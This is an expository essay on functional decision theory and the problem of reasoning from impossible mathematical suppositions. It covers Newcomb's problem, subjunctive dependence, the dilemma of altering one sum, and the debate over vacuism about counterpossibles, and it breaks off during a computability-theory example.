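# Reasoning from false mathematics in decision theory

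## Why functional decision theory asks about false mathematics

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice, a rule for identifying which of the available acts an agent ought to perform given her beliefs and goals. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) proposed it as a rival to the two established theories, causal decision theory and evidential decision theory. The paper's guiding example is a pair of working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. No signal passes between them and their circuits may have little in common, but someone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure the other shows it too, because both machines are working out the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a person and an accurate prediction of that person are related in the same way. If they are right, someone who wonders what would happen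 if she chose differently is partly wondering what would happen if a piece of mathematics came out differently. The theory's hardest problem arises because mathematics cannot come out differently.

### Newcomb's problem and three theories

The standard test for such theories is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first published in 1969. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent faces two boxes and may take both or only box B. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing, depending on what a predictor expected the agent to do. The predictor has been right 99% of the time in similar cases. If she expected the agent to take only box B, she put the million in it; if she expected the agent to take both, she left it empty. She did this before the agent arrived and has since left.

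An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news about the results. Learning that she had taken only box B would make her 99% confident of getting the million, so she values that act at $990,000. Learning that she had taken both boxes would leave her a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of $1,000, an average of $11,000, so she takes only box B.

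A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) asks which act would cause the best results. Box B already either contains the million or doesn't, and her choice can't change that. If *p* is her probability that the million is there, taking box B alone gets her *p* × $1,000,000 on average, and taking both boxes gets her exactly $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. So she takes both. The predictor can follow the same argument, so it typically leaves box B empty and she gets only $1,000.

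FDT evaluates the output of an agent's decision function rather than her physical act. A decision function is the mathematical function from an agent's beliefs, goals and situation to the act she chooses, and a follower of FDT asks which act would have the best results if her decision function output it. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the predictor achieved her accuracy by building some representation of the agent, perhaps a mental model or a computer simulation. If the function's output were "take both", the representation would very probably have yielded "take both" too, and box B would be empty. If the output were "take one", box B would very probably be full. The expected payoffs are again $11,000 for taking both boxes and $990,000 for taking one, so the FDT agent takes one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares both worked, has summarised the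 rule as choosing the output with the best effects "across all instances of that algorithm".

EDT and FDT agree here, so FDT needs some other advantage to justify any impossible mathematics it brings with it. Yudkowsky and Soares offer a blackmail case. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor then writes to ask her for $1,000, explaining that it sends such a letter only if the house is clean and she will pay, or the house has termites and she will not pay. A follower of EDT pays because, given the letter, paying is strong evidence that the house is clean. But paying does not remove termites, and followers of CDT and FDT both refuse. On this diagnosis, an EDT agent counts every correlation between her act and the world, while a CDT agent ignores one that matters, the correlation between her choice and a good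 prediction of it. FDT is meant to fall between them, so its followers need a way to say what would change if they chose otherwise and what would stay the same.

### Counterfactuals and the closest world

A counterfactual is a conditional about what would be so if something false were true. "If cats were able to talk, they would complain a lot" is an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. (Philosophers use the word a little more widely. A doctor who remarks that if Jones had swallowed arsenic he would have just the symptoms he now has may be arguing that Jones did swallow it.)

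Kment's *Counterfactuals and Explanation* states the standard rule for judging such sentences in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. "If *p* had been so, *q* would have been so" is true exactly when *q* holds in the closest worlds where *p* holds. The closest worlds are those most like ours by some ordering. *Conditionals* credits Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973) with the idea of departing from the actual world only as far as the "if" part requires.

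Whether a counterfactual is true then depends on which worlds count as closest. Suppose the agent took only box B and found the million. Would the box have been empty if she had taken both? Someone who keeps the past fixed will say no, because in the closest world the predictor still put the million in the box, and the agent leaves with $1,001,000. Someone who keeps the predictor's accuracy fixed will say yes. *Contingent Free Choice* (2019) calls the first assumption "independent free choice" and the second "contingent free choice".

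Both answers describe a possible world. A predictor with a 99% record is sometimes wrong, and she can also correctly predict that someone will two-box. FDT's preference for the second ordering therefore raises no special difficulty in itself. The difficulty comes from the reason FDT's defenders give for that preference.

### Subjunctive dependence

Functional decision theory asks about false mathematics because of a relation that Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. A physical system subjunctively depends on a function when the system behaves as it does because it computes that function. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) describes several implementations of one function as having identical results "for logical rather than causal reasons".

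The two calculators agree because they compute the same sum. Any two calculators on Earth also share a good deal of history, which might seem to explain the agreement. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore move them to different sides of the universe, where humans and aliens have discovered the axioms of arithmetic independently, and the calculators still agree.

In functional decision theory, causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. Suppose a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator shows. Her note depends on the display causally, and also subjunctively, because she would have written something else if the calculator had shown something else. But if the Paris calculator and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, neither colour depends on the other in either sense, because the Tokyo calculator would still be pink if the scribe had bought a green one.

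The difference affects what an FDT agent does. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor looks only at eye colour. The prediction does not depend on a blue-eyed agent's decision function, so a blue-eyed agent who follows FDT takes both boxes. The opposite extreme is a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins who reason identically in separate rooms. Each receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and her twin gets nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* entry calls cooperation between such twins "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that one twin's cooperation is good news about the other's choice but does not influence it. An FDT agent accepts that she has no causal influence and cooperates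 anyway, because both twins compute the same function, which will give them the same answer.

Imperfect copying weakens the connection between two machines but doesn't remove it. A cosmic ray might change one calculator's display, or a predictor's model might be slightly wrong, but one can still infer a lot about one machine from the other. A 99% accurate predictor is therefore good enough for the argument.

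### From a fixed function to a false sum

Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, explains how the impossibility arises. By the agent's decision function, defenders of FDT mean the particular function she actually computes. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, the conference version of the 2020 paper, use the term *de re* for this, meaning that the question is about the function itself rather than whatever might have fitted the description. Call this function *d* and its input *x*, which consists of her beliefs, her goals, and what she knows about the boxes.

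The value of *d* at *x* is a mathematical fact. If *d*(*x*) is "take one box", then it is "take one box" in every possible world, just as 6288 + 1048 is 7336 in every possible world. A different agent might compute a different function, and the same agent might have met a different input, but neither of those would make *this* function give another output on *this* input. Could an agent get round this by randomising? *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) contains a reply: a good decision process is deterministic even where the best strategy is a random mixture of acts, since the same relevant facts ought to produce the same output at another time and place. (The output can simply be "toss a coin".)

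To compare her options, the agent works out the value of taking one box by supposing that *d*(*x*) is "take one box", and the value of taking both by supposing that *d*(*x*) is "take both". A function has only one value for each input, so at least one of these suppositions is false, and a false mathematical statement could not have been true. An agent with ten options has to make at least nine such false suppositions.

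A follower of FDT who ends up taking one box has considered what would be true if her function had output "take both". That supposition is impossible in the same way as supposing that 6288 + 1048 is 7337, when it is 7336. A counterfactual whose "if" part could not have been true is called a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares openly rely on counterpossibles, and they draw a comparison with Fermat's last theorem: if the theorem were false, one would expect elliptic curves to have different properties, and similarly, if the FDT algorithm gave a different output, one should expect other things about the universe to be different.

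While she deliberates, the agent does not know which of her suppositions is impossible. Her ignorance makes the exercise feel ordinary, but it doesn't change what she is supposing. In the same way, 7337 doesn't become a possible answer to the sum just because a child is halfway through and doesn't know the answer yet.

The closest-world rule, as it stands, doesn't help her. Under the rule, she considers the closest possible world in which the "if" part holds, but *d*(*x*) has the same value in every possible world. Changing how she orders worlds by closeness wouldn't help, because there are no possible worlds with a different value to order.

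A CDT agent does not have this problem, at least not in the same form. She imagines her body reaching for both boxes, which is physically possible. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is her mistake. They argue that changing the act while holding the function and the prediction fixed is like imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for a sum that is still 7336. This is a good objection to her way of imagining, but what she imagines is still possible, because a broken calculator could show 3159. The FDT agent keeps the calculator working, and so has to imagine that the sum itself is 3159, which is mathematically impossible.

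They also reply that in a deterministic world a CDT agent can physically perform only one act, so she too is imagining things that cannot happen when she weighs the others. The parallel is only partial. Given a slightly different past, she might have acted differently, so the closest-world rule still has possible worlds to select from. But no change to the past or the laws of physics would make 6288 + 1048 equal 7337.

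### What the theory's authors concede

Yudkowsky and Soares write that nobody has a satisfactory account of counterpossible reasoning, and they call this "the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT at this time". They also grant that their formula for FDT, which assumes a map of what depends on what, rests on "shakier philosophical foundations" than the corresponding formula for CDT. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has explained how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for the other kinds of subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

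Levinstein and Soares also admit that there is as yet no full theory of counterpossibles, and that for FDT to succeed "a more worked out theory is necessary", unless somebody finds another way to specify FDT. They add that the theory must explain when two different functions are similar enough to vary together, since a predictor may be running only a decent approximation of the agent's function. Still, they think it is clear what an FDT agent should believe in every case their paper considers, because any acceptable theory will have all instances of the same function vary together.

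They already knew about these problems. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) criticizes causal counterfactuals for neglecting logical constraints, and in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein tried to do better with graphs and with proof search. Logicians have also kept working on such conditionals, and *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026) is a recent example. Kocurek, who favours CDT, thinks the problem can be solved but calls the best way to solve it an open question. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* instead presents a version of FDT that ignores counterpossibles entirely.

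Yudkowsky and Soares do not concede that the gap counts against the idea behind FDT, and they call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures, even though either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. They also observe that an FDT agent doesn't need to handle counterpossibles in general, only questions such as how a particular predictor's prediction would change if her function had a different output. People seem to handle such questions fairly well, since they can often tell when somebody is predicting them and take it into account. In Yudkowsky and Soares's view, the scenarios the agent imagines are working tools, like notes on scratch paper, so she doesn't need to believe that strange worlds exist.

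These are decent reasons to expect a usable method, but weaker evidence that there is something for the method to get right. A person who reasons well about being predicted may only be asking how people who choose as she does tend to fare, without supposing any false mathematics. The difficulty is merely technical only if the question of what would be true if *d*(*x*) were different has an answer that doesn't depend on who is imagining it. In Newcomb's problem, that answer has to be that box B would probably be empty. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks whether there are any "correct" counterfactuals, or whether people fool themselves by setting up decision problems with the agent already separated from the rest of the world. It leaves the question open, since calling counterfactuals the agent's own invention doesn't explain how she chooses well with them. But if there are no correct counterfactuals,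 then one of the two figures that an FDT agent compares, the $990,000 or the $11,000, reflects only how she happened to imagine a falsehood.

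## The dilemma: what else changes if one sum is different

Suppose that 6288 + 1048 were 7337 instead of 7336. Would 6288 + 1049 then be 7338, or would it still be 7337? Nobody can say without first deciding how much of the rest of arithmetic to keep. An FDT agent faces the same decision when she supposes that her function gave a different output, and there is a short argument that no way of making it will help her:

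1. The agent supposes something false about mathematics, for example that 6288 + 1048 is 7337.
2. Under this supposition, she either keeps the rest of arithmetic or gives some of it up.
3. If she keeps it, a contradiction follows.
4. A contradiction entails every statement, so box B would be empty and it would also be full.
5. If she gives some of it up, the change spreads from one sum to others, and nothing in arithmetic tells her where to stop it.

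So she concludes either that everything would be true, or something that depends on where she happened to stop.

Most replies reject one of these steps. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Schwarz questions step 1. He asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act, which is possible. Some logicians reject step 4, which relies on a rule of classical logic called explosion. So do philosophers who allow impossible worlds, where a statement can hold without its consequences. The graphs that Soares and Fallenstein tried answer step 5, because whoever draws the graph decides in advance what changes with what. Their proof search and the method of giving probabilities to mathematical statements both work around step 3. A contradiction may follow, but perhaps an agent with limited time can reason usefully without finding it. Williamson,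 in *Counterpossibles*, defends vacuism, the view that every counterpossible is true, so he can accept steps 3 and 4.

### Keeping the rest of arithmetic

Two rules are enough to define addition on the whole numbers. If S(*n*) is the successor of *n*, meaning the next number after it, the rules are:

- *a* + 0 = *a*
- *a* + S(*b*) = S(*a* + *b*)

The first rule gives 6288 + 0 = 6288. Each use of the second rule adds one to both sides, so 1048 uses give 6288 + 1048 = 7336. An agent who keeps these rules is therefore committed to 7336, whatever else she supposes. If she also supposes that the sum is 7337, it follows that 7336 = 7337.

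Two numbers with the same successor are the same number, by another axiom of arithmetic. She can therefore subtract one from each side to get 7335 = 7336, and after 7336 such steps in all she gets 0 = 1. But 1 is the successor of 0, and by a further axiom 0 is not the successor of any number, so 0 ≠ 1, which contradicts 0 = 1.

From 0 = 1, she can use explosion to prove that box B is empty. Since 0 = 1, the statement "0 = 1 or box B is empty" is true, because an "or" statement needs only one true part. But 0 ≠ 1 rules out the first part, so box B is empty. The same argument with "full" in place of "empty" proves that box B is full. Schwarz adds that the box would also contain a round square, and concludes that if supposition works like this, "FDT is doomed". *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* accepts that the output an agent supposes may be impossible, but expresses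 the hope that she can still derive its implications. Here she can derive them, but explosion also lets her derive their negations.

Rejecting explosion isn't enough, because she also has to block some step between 7336 = 7337 and 0 = 1. If 0 = 1, then *n* × 0 = *n* × 1 for any number *n*, so every number is 0. Her $990,000 for taking one box and her $11,000 for taking both are then the same amount.

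There are systems that do this. Priest (1997), in *Inconsistent models of arithmetic part I*, studied models that keep every truth of first-order arithmetic and make further statements true as well. They use a logic called LP, the Logic of Paradox, in which a statement can be both true and false. In the simplest of these models, all the numbers from some point onwards merge into one. If they merge from 7336 onwards, then 6288 + 1048 is both 7336 and 7337, but 0 and 1 stay apart. The cost, as Tedder (2014), in *Axioms for Finite Collapse Models of Arithmetic*, points out, is that LP gives up modus ponens, the step from "if *p* then *q*" and "*p*" to "*q*", and almost every other usual inference with conditionals. That is what stops the descent to 0 = 1, but an agent working out what would happen if she took both boxes could use some of those inferences. The merging also still makes $990,000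 equal to $11,000, since both figures are above 7336. (If she counted in thousands of dollars, 990 and 11 would stay apart, but her choice shouldn't depend on that.)

*Contaminated Worlds Theory*, a blog post, instead tries to use explosion. Only a false supposition about what the agent's function outputs leads to a contradiction, so she could discard every option that leads to one and take the option that is left. The post describes this as speculative, and it has a serious problem, which is that any option would pass the test if her function outputs it, however bad the option is. If her function in fact outputs "take both", then supposing that it outputs "take one" leads to a contradiction, so she discards that option and takes both.

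A natural reply is that nobody who wonders about a different sum means to keep everything else. Suppose someone is asked for 5 + 7 and answers 11. Would he have been right if 5 + 7 were 13? Williamson argues that the case for "yes" is as strong as the case for "no". If 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and after another eleven steps 0 would be 1, so someone who got 0 answers right would have got 1 right. Berto, French and colleagues (2017) reply in *Williamson on Counterpossibles* that the two cases need different amounts of arithmetic. The case for "no" requires keeping only the question, his answer and the fact that 11 is not 13. Williamson's case for "yes" also requires the rules for stepping down, the very rules one would expect to lose if 5 + 7 were 13.

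Berto and colleagues allow that mathematicians keep those rules when they suppose that there is a largest prime in order to prove that there isn't one. But the mathematicians are looking for a contradiction. An FDT agent wants to know what is in box B, so she has good reason to keep fewer of the rules.

### Giving some of arithmetic up

In *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference*, Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2017) compare the descent to 0 = 1 with a bad argument about a jacket. John wore a green jacket to a photo shoot. The argument is that if he had worn a blue one, the blue jacket would have been green, because the jacket he wore was green. The mistake is to keep assuming that the jacket he wore was green while supposing that he wore a blue one. In the same way, someone who supposes that 6288 + 1048 is 7337 should stop assuming that it is 7336.

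It's clear what else would change in the jacket example, since the green one would have been somewhere else, but it's much less clear what else would change if the sum were different. The table compares ordinary addition with three ways of making 6288 + 1048 equal 7337.

| Sum | Ordinary addition | One pair altered | Alteration carried forward | Every sum raised by one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6288 + 0 | 6288 | 6288 | 6288 | 6289 |
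| 6288 + 1047 | 7335 | 7335 | 7335 | 7336 |
| 6288 + 1048 | 7336 | 7337 | 7337 | 7337 |
| 6288 + 1049 | 7337 | 7337 | 7338 | 7338 |
| 1048 + 6288 | 7336 | 7336 | 7336 | 7337 |
| 6288 + 6288 | 12576 | 12576 | 12577 | 12577 |
| 2 + 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The smallest change makes 6288 + 1048 equal 7337 instead of 7336 and leaves every other sum alone. This involves no contradiction, since a function can have any values, but the altered function breaks several rules of addition. Going from 6288 + 1047 to 6288 + 1048 now raises the total by two instead of one, and going on to 6288 + 1049 doesn't raise it at all. The order of the numbers now matters, because 1048 + 6288 is still 7336. The grouping matters too, because (6288 + 1047) + 1 is 7336 but 6288 + (1047 + 1) is 7337. Subtraction also fails, since 7337 − 6288 has two answers, 1048 and 1049, and 7336 − 6288 has none.

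One could repair the step to 6288 + 1049 by making 6288 + *b* one higher than usual whenever *b* is 1048 or more. This changes infinitely many sums instead of one. The sum still jumps by two when *b* goes from 1047 to 1048, and the order of addition now matters for infinitely many pairs. In addition, 6288 + 6288 is now 12577, which is odd, so either twice 6288 is odd or doubling a number is no longer the same as adding it to itself.

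The jump disappears only if earlier sums change too, and the simplest way to change them is to raise every sum by one. The resulting system is surprisingly well behaved, since increasing either number by one still raises the total by one, and order and grouping still don't matter. The only one of these rules it breaks is *a* + 0 = *a*. But it changes every sum in arithmetic, including 2 + 2, which becomes 5.

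Arithmetic doesn't settle whether it is a smaller change to alter one sum and break several rules, or to break one rule and alter every sum. Baron and colleagues propose making the change, keeping as much of the rest as possible without a contradiction and, if there are several ways to do that, choosing whichever one is of interest. They see this choice as an ordinary part of judging any counterfactual. For example, people who wonder whether a bottle would have broken if Suzy hadn't thrown a rock at it don't work out how her arm could have moved without the rock moving. They deal only with the contradictions that bear on the question.

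Baron and colleagues' own example suggests that this is harder than it sounds. Some North American cicadas emerge every 13 years and, because 13 is prime, they seldom coincide with predators on shorter cycles. Baron and colleagues ask what would happen if 13 were 2 × 6. They replace multiplication with a function that gives 13 for 2 and 6 and otherwise works as usual. They conclude that predators with two-year and six-year cycles would then coincide with the cicadas, so a 13-year cycle wouldn't evolve. But they haven't changed addition. A predator that emerges every six years comes out in year 6 and year 12, and would come out in year 13 only if 6 + 6 were also 13.

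We must also decide which physical things change along with the numbers. Baron and colleagues see that if every link between numbers and the world stayed in place, a change to arithmetic might turn the inverse square law of gravity into something like an inverse cube law, and then there would be no galaxies or cicadas. So they keep only the link between numbers and the length of the cicadas' life cycles. They don't try to justify this choice, because they assume that the conditionals they want are true and ask only what one must keep to make them true. A follower of FDT can't do the same in Newcomb's problem, because the dispute is about whether box B would be empty if her function gave a different output. She can't keep the link between her function and the prediction merely because it gives the answer she wants.

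How far the change spreads can determine what the agent does. Suppose the predictor has never modelled her facing exactly $1,000 in box A, but has modelled her with $900 and with $1,100 and seen her take one box each time. If she alters her function only for the $1,000 case, the predictor still fills box B, and taking both boxes gets her $1,001,000. If the alteration spreads to the neighbouring cases, box B is empty and she gets $1,000. Schwarz raises the related question of which other outputs the agent may keep when she alters one. He points out that if she can't keep the others, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

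Yudkowsky and Soares considered an operator that would work out what else changes if any given mathematical statement were different. With it, an agent could ask how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. They write that it isn't clear how to define such an operator, so their formula relies instead on an assumed map of what depends on what. Whoever draws that map must decide in advance how far each change spreads.

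Tump (2021), in *Mathematical counterfactuals with number-theoretic antecedents and extra-mathematical explanation*, raises a different objection, that once Baron and colleagues have altered the structure of the numbers, their conditional is no longer about the natural numbers. One could similarly say that none of the altered columns in the table is about addition, which still gives 7336. Baron and colleagues had already answered a worry of this kind by arguing that one can stipulate that a supposition about 17 is about 17, just as one can stipulate that a supposition about Nixon is about Nixon. They also argue that even if 17 were not prime, it would still come between 16 and 18. This may be enough to keep the supposition about 17, but it leaves open which of 17's other properties would survive.

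### Other false answers to the same sum

Some false sums do much less damage than others. Suppose that 6288 + 1048 were 7346. Keeping the rules for addition gives 7336 = 7346, and subtracting 1 from each side 7336 times gives 0 = 10. This contradicts ordinary arithmetic, but giving up one axiom, that 0 is not the successor of any number, removes the contradiction. The result can be arithmetic modulo 10, in which the numbers run from 0 to 9 and then start again at 0, like the last digit of a car's mileage counter. Both rules for addition still hold, and so does the rule that numbers with the same successor are the same.

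If the sum were 7337, giving up the same axiom would leave 0 = 1. The only system that fits has a single number, which is its own successor. It contains no contradiction, but every equation in it is true, so it is useless for comparing amounts of money. In general, a sum that is too large by *k* would be correct in arithmetic modulo *k*. How much one has to give up therefore depends on the supposed false answer as well as on the rules one wants to keep.

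This is little help to an FDT agent. In arithmetic modulo 10, the sum is 7346 only because 7346 and 7336 are the same number, so 7336 is still a correct answer. Yudkowsky and Soares state their example as an inequality, 6288 + 1048 ≠ 7336, which is not true in arithmetic modulo 10. The agent likewise has to suppose that her function outputs "take both" *instead of* "take one". She has nothing to choose between in a system where the function outputs both because they are the same act.

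### When only the notation changes

Changing what the symbols mean can also make the sentence "6288 + 1048 = 7336" false without altering any mathematics. If all the numerals are in base nine, the correct answer is 7347. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* mentions a stranger convention that uses base 10 to the left of the equals sign and base 16 to the right. The correct answer would then be written 1CA8, and "7336" would stand for 29,494. The post also imagines that "1048" might name some other number, or that the plus sign might stand for a different operation. If it stood for subtraction, "6288 + 1048" would be 5240. In all of these cases, six thousand two hundred and eighty-eight plus one thousand and forty-eight is still seven thousand three hundred and thirty-six.

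The post lists these alongside two readings that do alter the mathematics. One takes the inequality literally and keeps everything else, which soon implies that no number equals itself. The other changes addition only for 6288 and 1048. The post concludes that addition would then be neither associative nor commutative, meaning that both grouping and order would matter. It is right about grouping, but order would matter only if 6288 + 1048 changed and 1048 + 6288 did not.

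Changing the notation avoids the dilemma because it leaves everything else as it was, but for the same reason it doesn't help in Newcomb's problem. If "take both" meant taking only box B, an agent whose function output "take both" would take only box B, and the predictor, expecting this, would still have put the million in it.

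## Whether every conditional with an impossible antecedent is true

Vacuism, the orthodox view, holds that every counterpossible is true. A counterpossible is a conditional whose antecedent, or "if" part, is impossible. According to vacuism, if 6288 + 1048 were 7337, box B would be empty, but it would also be full, and it would be raining in Paris.

### How the closest-world rule leads to vacuism

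Under the closest-world rule, a counterfactual is false only if its "then" part fails in one of the closest worlds where its "if" part holds. If the "if" part holds in no possible world, the counterfactual is therefore true whatever its "then" part is. In the same way, "every unicorn in this garden is asleep" is true of a garden with no unicorns.

Williamson argues in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* that one can't fix this by declaring all counterpossibles false. He assumes that the truth of "if *p* were so, *q* would be so" depends only on which possible worlds make *p* true and which of those also make *q* true. If *p* is impossible, no possible world makes it true, whatever *q* is, so counterpossibles must be either all true or all false. But "if *p* were so, *p* would be so" is surely true even when *p* is impossible, so they must all be true.

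He also has a shorter argument. If *p* could not hold without *q*, then *q* would hold if *p* did. An impossible *p* can't hold at all, so it can't hold without *q*, whatever *q* is.

David Lewis (1973) gives an argument that reaches the same result for contradictions without using possible worlds. Suppose it were both raining and not raining. Then it would be both raining and not raining. Anything that logically follows from what would be true would also be true, and by explosion everything follows from a contradiction. So everything would be true. The argument also covers an FDT agent who supposes a false sum while keeping the axioms of arithmetic, because the sum contradicts those axioms, though it doesn't contradict itself by logic alone.

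Berto and colleagues deny that if something would be so, everything that follows from it would be so too. They think it wrong to say that if 2 both were and were not equal to 3, it would be raining and not raining, and their semantics adds impossible worlds so that such conditionals can be false. They keep the usual rule whenever the "if" part could have been true, so ordinary counterfactual reasoning is unaffected. Williamson is suspicious of such exceptions because people seldom suppose impossible things, which makes it hard to see how they would have come to use an "if" whose logic changes only when they do. Berto and colleagues' semantics suggests an answer: the rule for "if" stays the same, but the impossible worlds it applies to need not obey the usual logic.

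The two sides also disagree about whether a counterfactual stays true when one name for a thing is swapped for another. Hesperus and Phosphorus are both the planet Venus, so if a rocket would have hit Hesperus had it stayed on course, it would also have hit Phosphorus. Williamson holds that counterfactuals always allow such swaps, because they are about things and not about how people describe them. Defenders of FDT need him to be wrong. "6288 + 1048" and "7336" stand for one number, so if swaps were always allowed, supposing that 6288 + 1048 were 7337 would amount to supposing that 7336 were 7337. Likewise, if an agent's function in fact outputs "take one", supposing that it outputs "take both" would amount to supposing that the two acts are the same. Berto and colleagues reply that the swap is safe in the rocket case only because the rocket could have stayed on course. If Hesperus had not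 been Phosphorus, they argue, it doesn't follow that Phosphorus would not have been Phosphorus.

### Impossible suppositions in proofs

Mathematicians reason from impossible suppositions whenever they prove something by contradiction, and Williamson regards these proofs as strong evidence for vacuism. One of his examples is a proof that there is no largest prime. The proof uses *p*!, the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to *p*.

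- If *p* were the largest prime, *p*! + 1 would be prime, because dividing it by any number from 2 to *p* leaves a remainder of 1, and there would be no larger primes to divide it.
- If *p* were the largest prime, *p*! + 1 would not be prime, because it is larger than *p*.

If *p* were the largest prime, *p*! + 1 would be prime, because no prime up to *p* divides it, but if *p* were the largest prime, *p*! + 1 would also not be prime, because it is larger than *p*. So if *p* were the largest prime, *p*! + 1 would be both prime and not prime. Since no number is both, there is no largest prime. All three conditionals are counterpossibles, and mathematicians accept them. Williamson argues that this proof is a problem for anyone who allows worlds where a supposition holds but some of its consequences don't. Such worlds are meant to make some counterpossibles false, and those most at risk lead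 from a hidden absurdity to an obvious one, as these do.

Berto and colleagues point out that, on either view, anyone may conclude that *p* is not so from "if *p* were so, *q* would be so" and "*q* is not so". They also suggest that "would" in these conditionals may only mark the "if" part as an assumption that the mathematician will later drop. They give more space to another reply, that a counterfactual's truth depends on what the people in the conversation are keeping fixed. People working through a proof keep ordinary addition and multiplication fixed, so all three conditionals are true. In a discussion of whether the numbers run out, someone could set aside the rule that every number has a successor and rightly say that if there were a greatest number, there would be a greatest prime.

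Williamson agrees that context matters. Whether Julius Caesar would have used catapults or nuclear weapons if he had been in command in the Korean War depends on what one keeps fixed. But he thinks context affects only how close the worlds are, and can't add new ones. He also argues that if people could drop arithmetic when a supposition required it, they ought to do so on concluding that *p*! + 1 would be both prime and not prime, yet they still find the proof compelling. This is a fair observation, but readers of a proof by contradiction expect a contradiction, so they have no reason to change their assumptions when they reach it.

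Such proofs do show that some counterpossibles with absurd "then" parts are true. Inferring vacuism from this requires the further claim that people must keep all of mathematics fixed in every other conversation too, and Berto and colleagues deny that claim.

### Are the counterexamples an illusion?

People usually reject vacuism because of examples, the best known of which comes from the philosopher Daniel Nolan. It is impossible to square the circle, which means constructing a square equal in area to a given circle with only a ruler and compass. If Thomas Hobbes had secretly done it, sick children in the mountains of South America surely would not have cared, since they would never have heard about it. But vacuism implies that if he had done it, they would have cared.

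Williamson finds this example intuitively appealing but tries to explain the appeal away. He thinks people judge a conditional by supposing the "if" part, judging the "then" part under that supposition, and giving the whole conditional the same verdict. As a result, anyone who accepts "if *p* were so, *q* would be so" rejects "if *p* were so, *q* would not be so". This rule of thumb works well when *p* is possible, but it fails for the proof about primes, where people accept both conditionals.

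Another of Williamson's examples is "if 289 were divisible by 3, 290 would be too". It looks false, since the number after a multiple of 3 is never a multiple of 3. But 288 is a multiple of 3. If 289 were one too, their difference, 1, would be divisible by 3, and so would every other whole number, including 290. He thinks people reject the conditional because they think of the short argument before the longer one. He also thinks defenders of impossible worlds mistake the conclusion people reach first for what holds in the closest world.

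If he is right, the same explanation would apply to Newcomb's problem. When an agent imagines that her function outputs "take both", she thinks of an empty box first, because she knows that the predictor is usually right. A proof that the box would be full goes through 0 = 1 and takes longer to find. Her figure of $11,000 would then reflect only which argument she thought of first.

Berto and colleagues call the rule of thumb ad hoc because the only evidence they see for it is the judgements it is meant to discredit. This seems too harsh, because Williamson cites psychological evidence that people treat conditionals with the same "if" part and opposite "then" parts as inconsistent. They also object that people can deny that the children would have cared without first deciding that they *wouldn't* have. Williamson saw their criticisms while writing his longer paper, which contains an answer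 to this objection: supposing the "if" part and rejecting the "then" part leads directly to the denial.

Their other examples are harder to answer. "If it were raining and not raining, it would be Tuesday" and "if it were raining and not raining, it would not be Tuesday" both seem false. Someone who rejects a conditional only because she has accepted its opposite could never reject both. Saying that she judges each "then" part directly does not obviously help either, because a person who imagines contradictory weather has no opinion about the day of the week, which is different from rejecting a statement about it.

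Williamson also compares counterpossibles with the sentence "every dolphin in Oxford has arms and legs". It sounds false, but modern logicians count it as true because there are no dolphins in Oxford. He suggests that people should learn to overrule their first reaction to counterpossibles too. Berto and colleagues reply that the comparison assumes what is in dispute, that there are no circumstances, even impossible ones, in which Hobbes squares the circle. They add that medieval logicians such as Ockham and Buridan had precise theories on which all such empty generalisations are false.

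Williamson's explanation shows how a vacuist can accommodate these examples. It would be more convincing if he could also show that people make mistakes about counterpossibles that both sides recognise as mistakes. Proofs by contradiction don't provide examples of this, because people usually get them right.

### A case from computability theory

Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, tries to refute vacuism without relying on intuitions about Hobbes. His examples come from computability theory, the study of which problems an algorithm could solve. A problem is decidable if some algorithm would always answer it correctly in a finite number of steps. Three problems that are not decidable matter here:

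- the validity problem, which asks whether a given sentence of predicate logic is logically valid;
- the halting problem, which asks whether a computer given a certain input will eventually stop;
- arithmetical truth, which asks whether a given sentence of arithmetic is true.

Jenny holds that if the validity problem were decidable, the halting problem would be decidable too. For any program, one can write a sentence of logic that is valid exactly when the program halts, so a test for validity would also be a test for halting. But he denies that if the validity problem were decidable, arithmetical truth would be decidable. Even a machine that could look up whether any sentence of logic is valid could not compute all the truths of arithmetic.

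He argues that the shared "if" part is impossible, not merely beyond present technology. Algorithms are abstract objects, so if no algorithm for the validity problem exists, none could have existed. Vacuism therefore implies that both conditionals are true.

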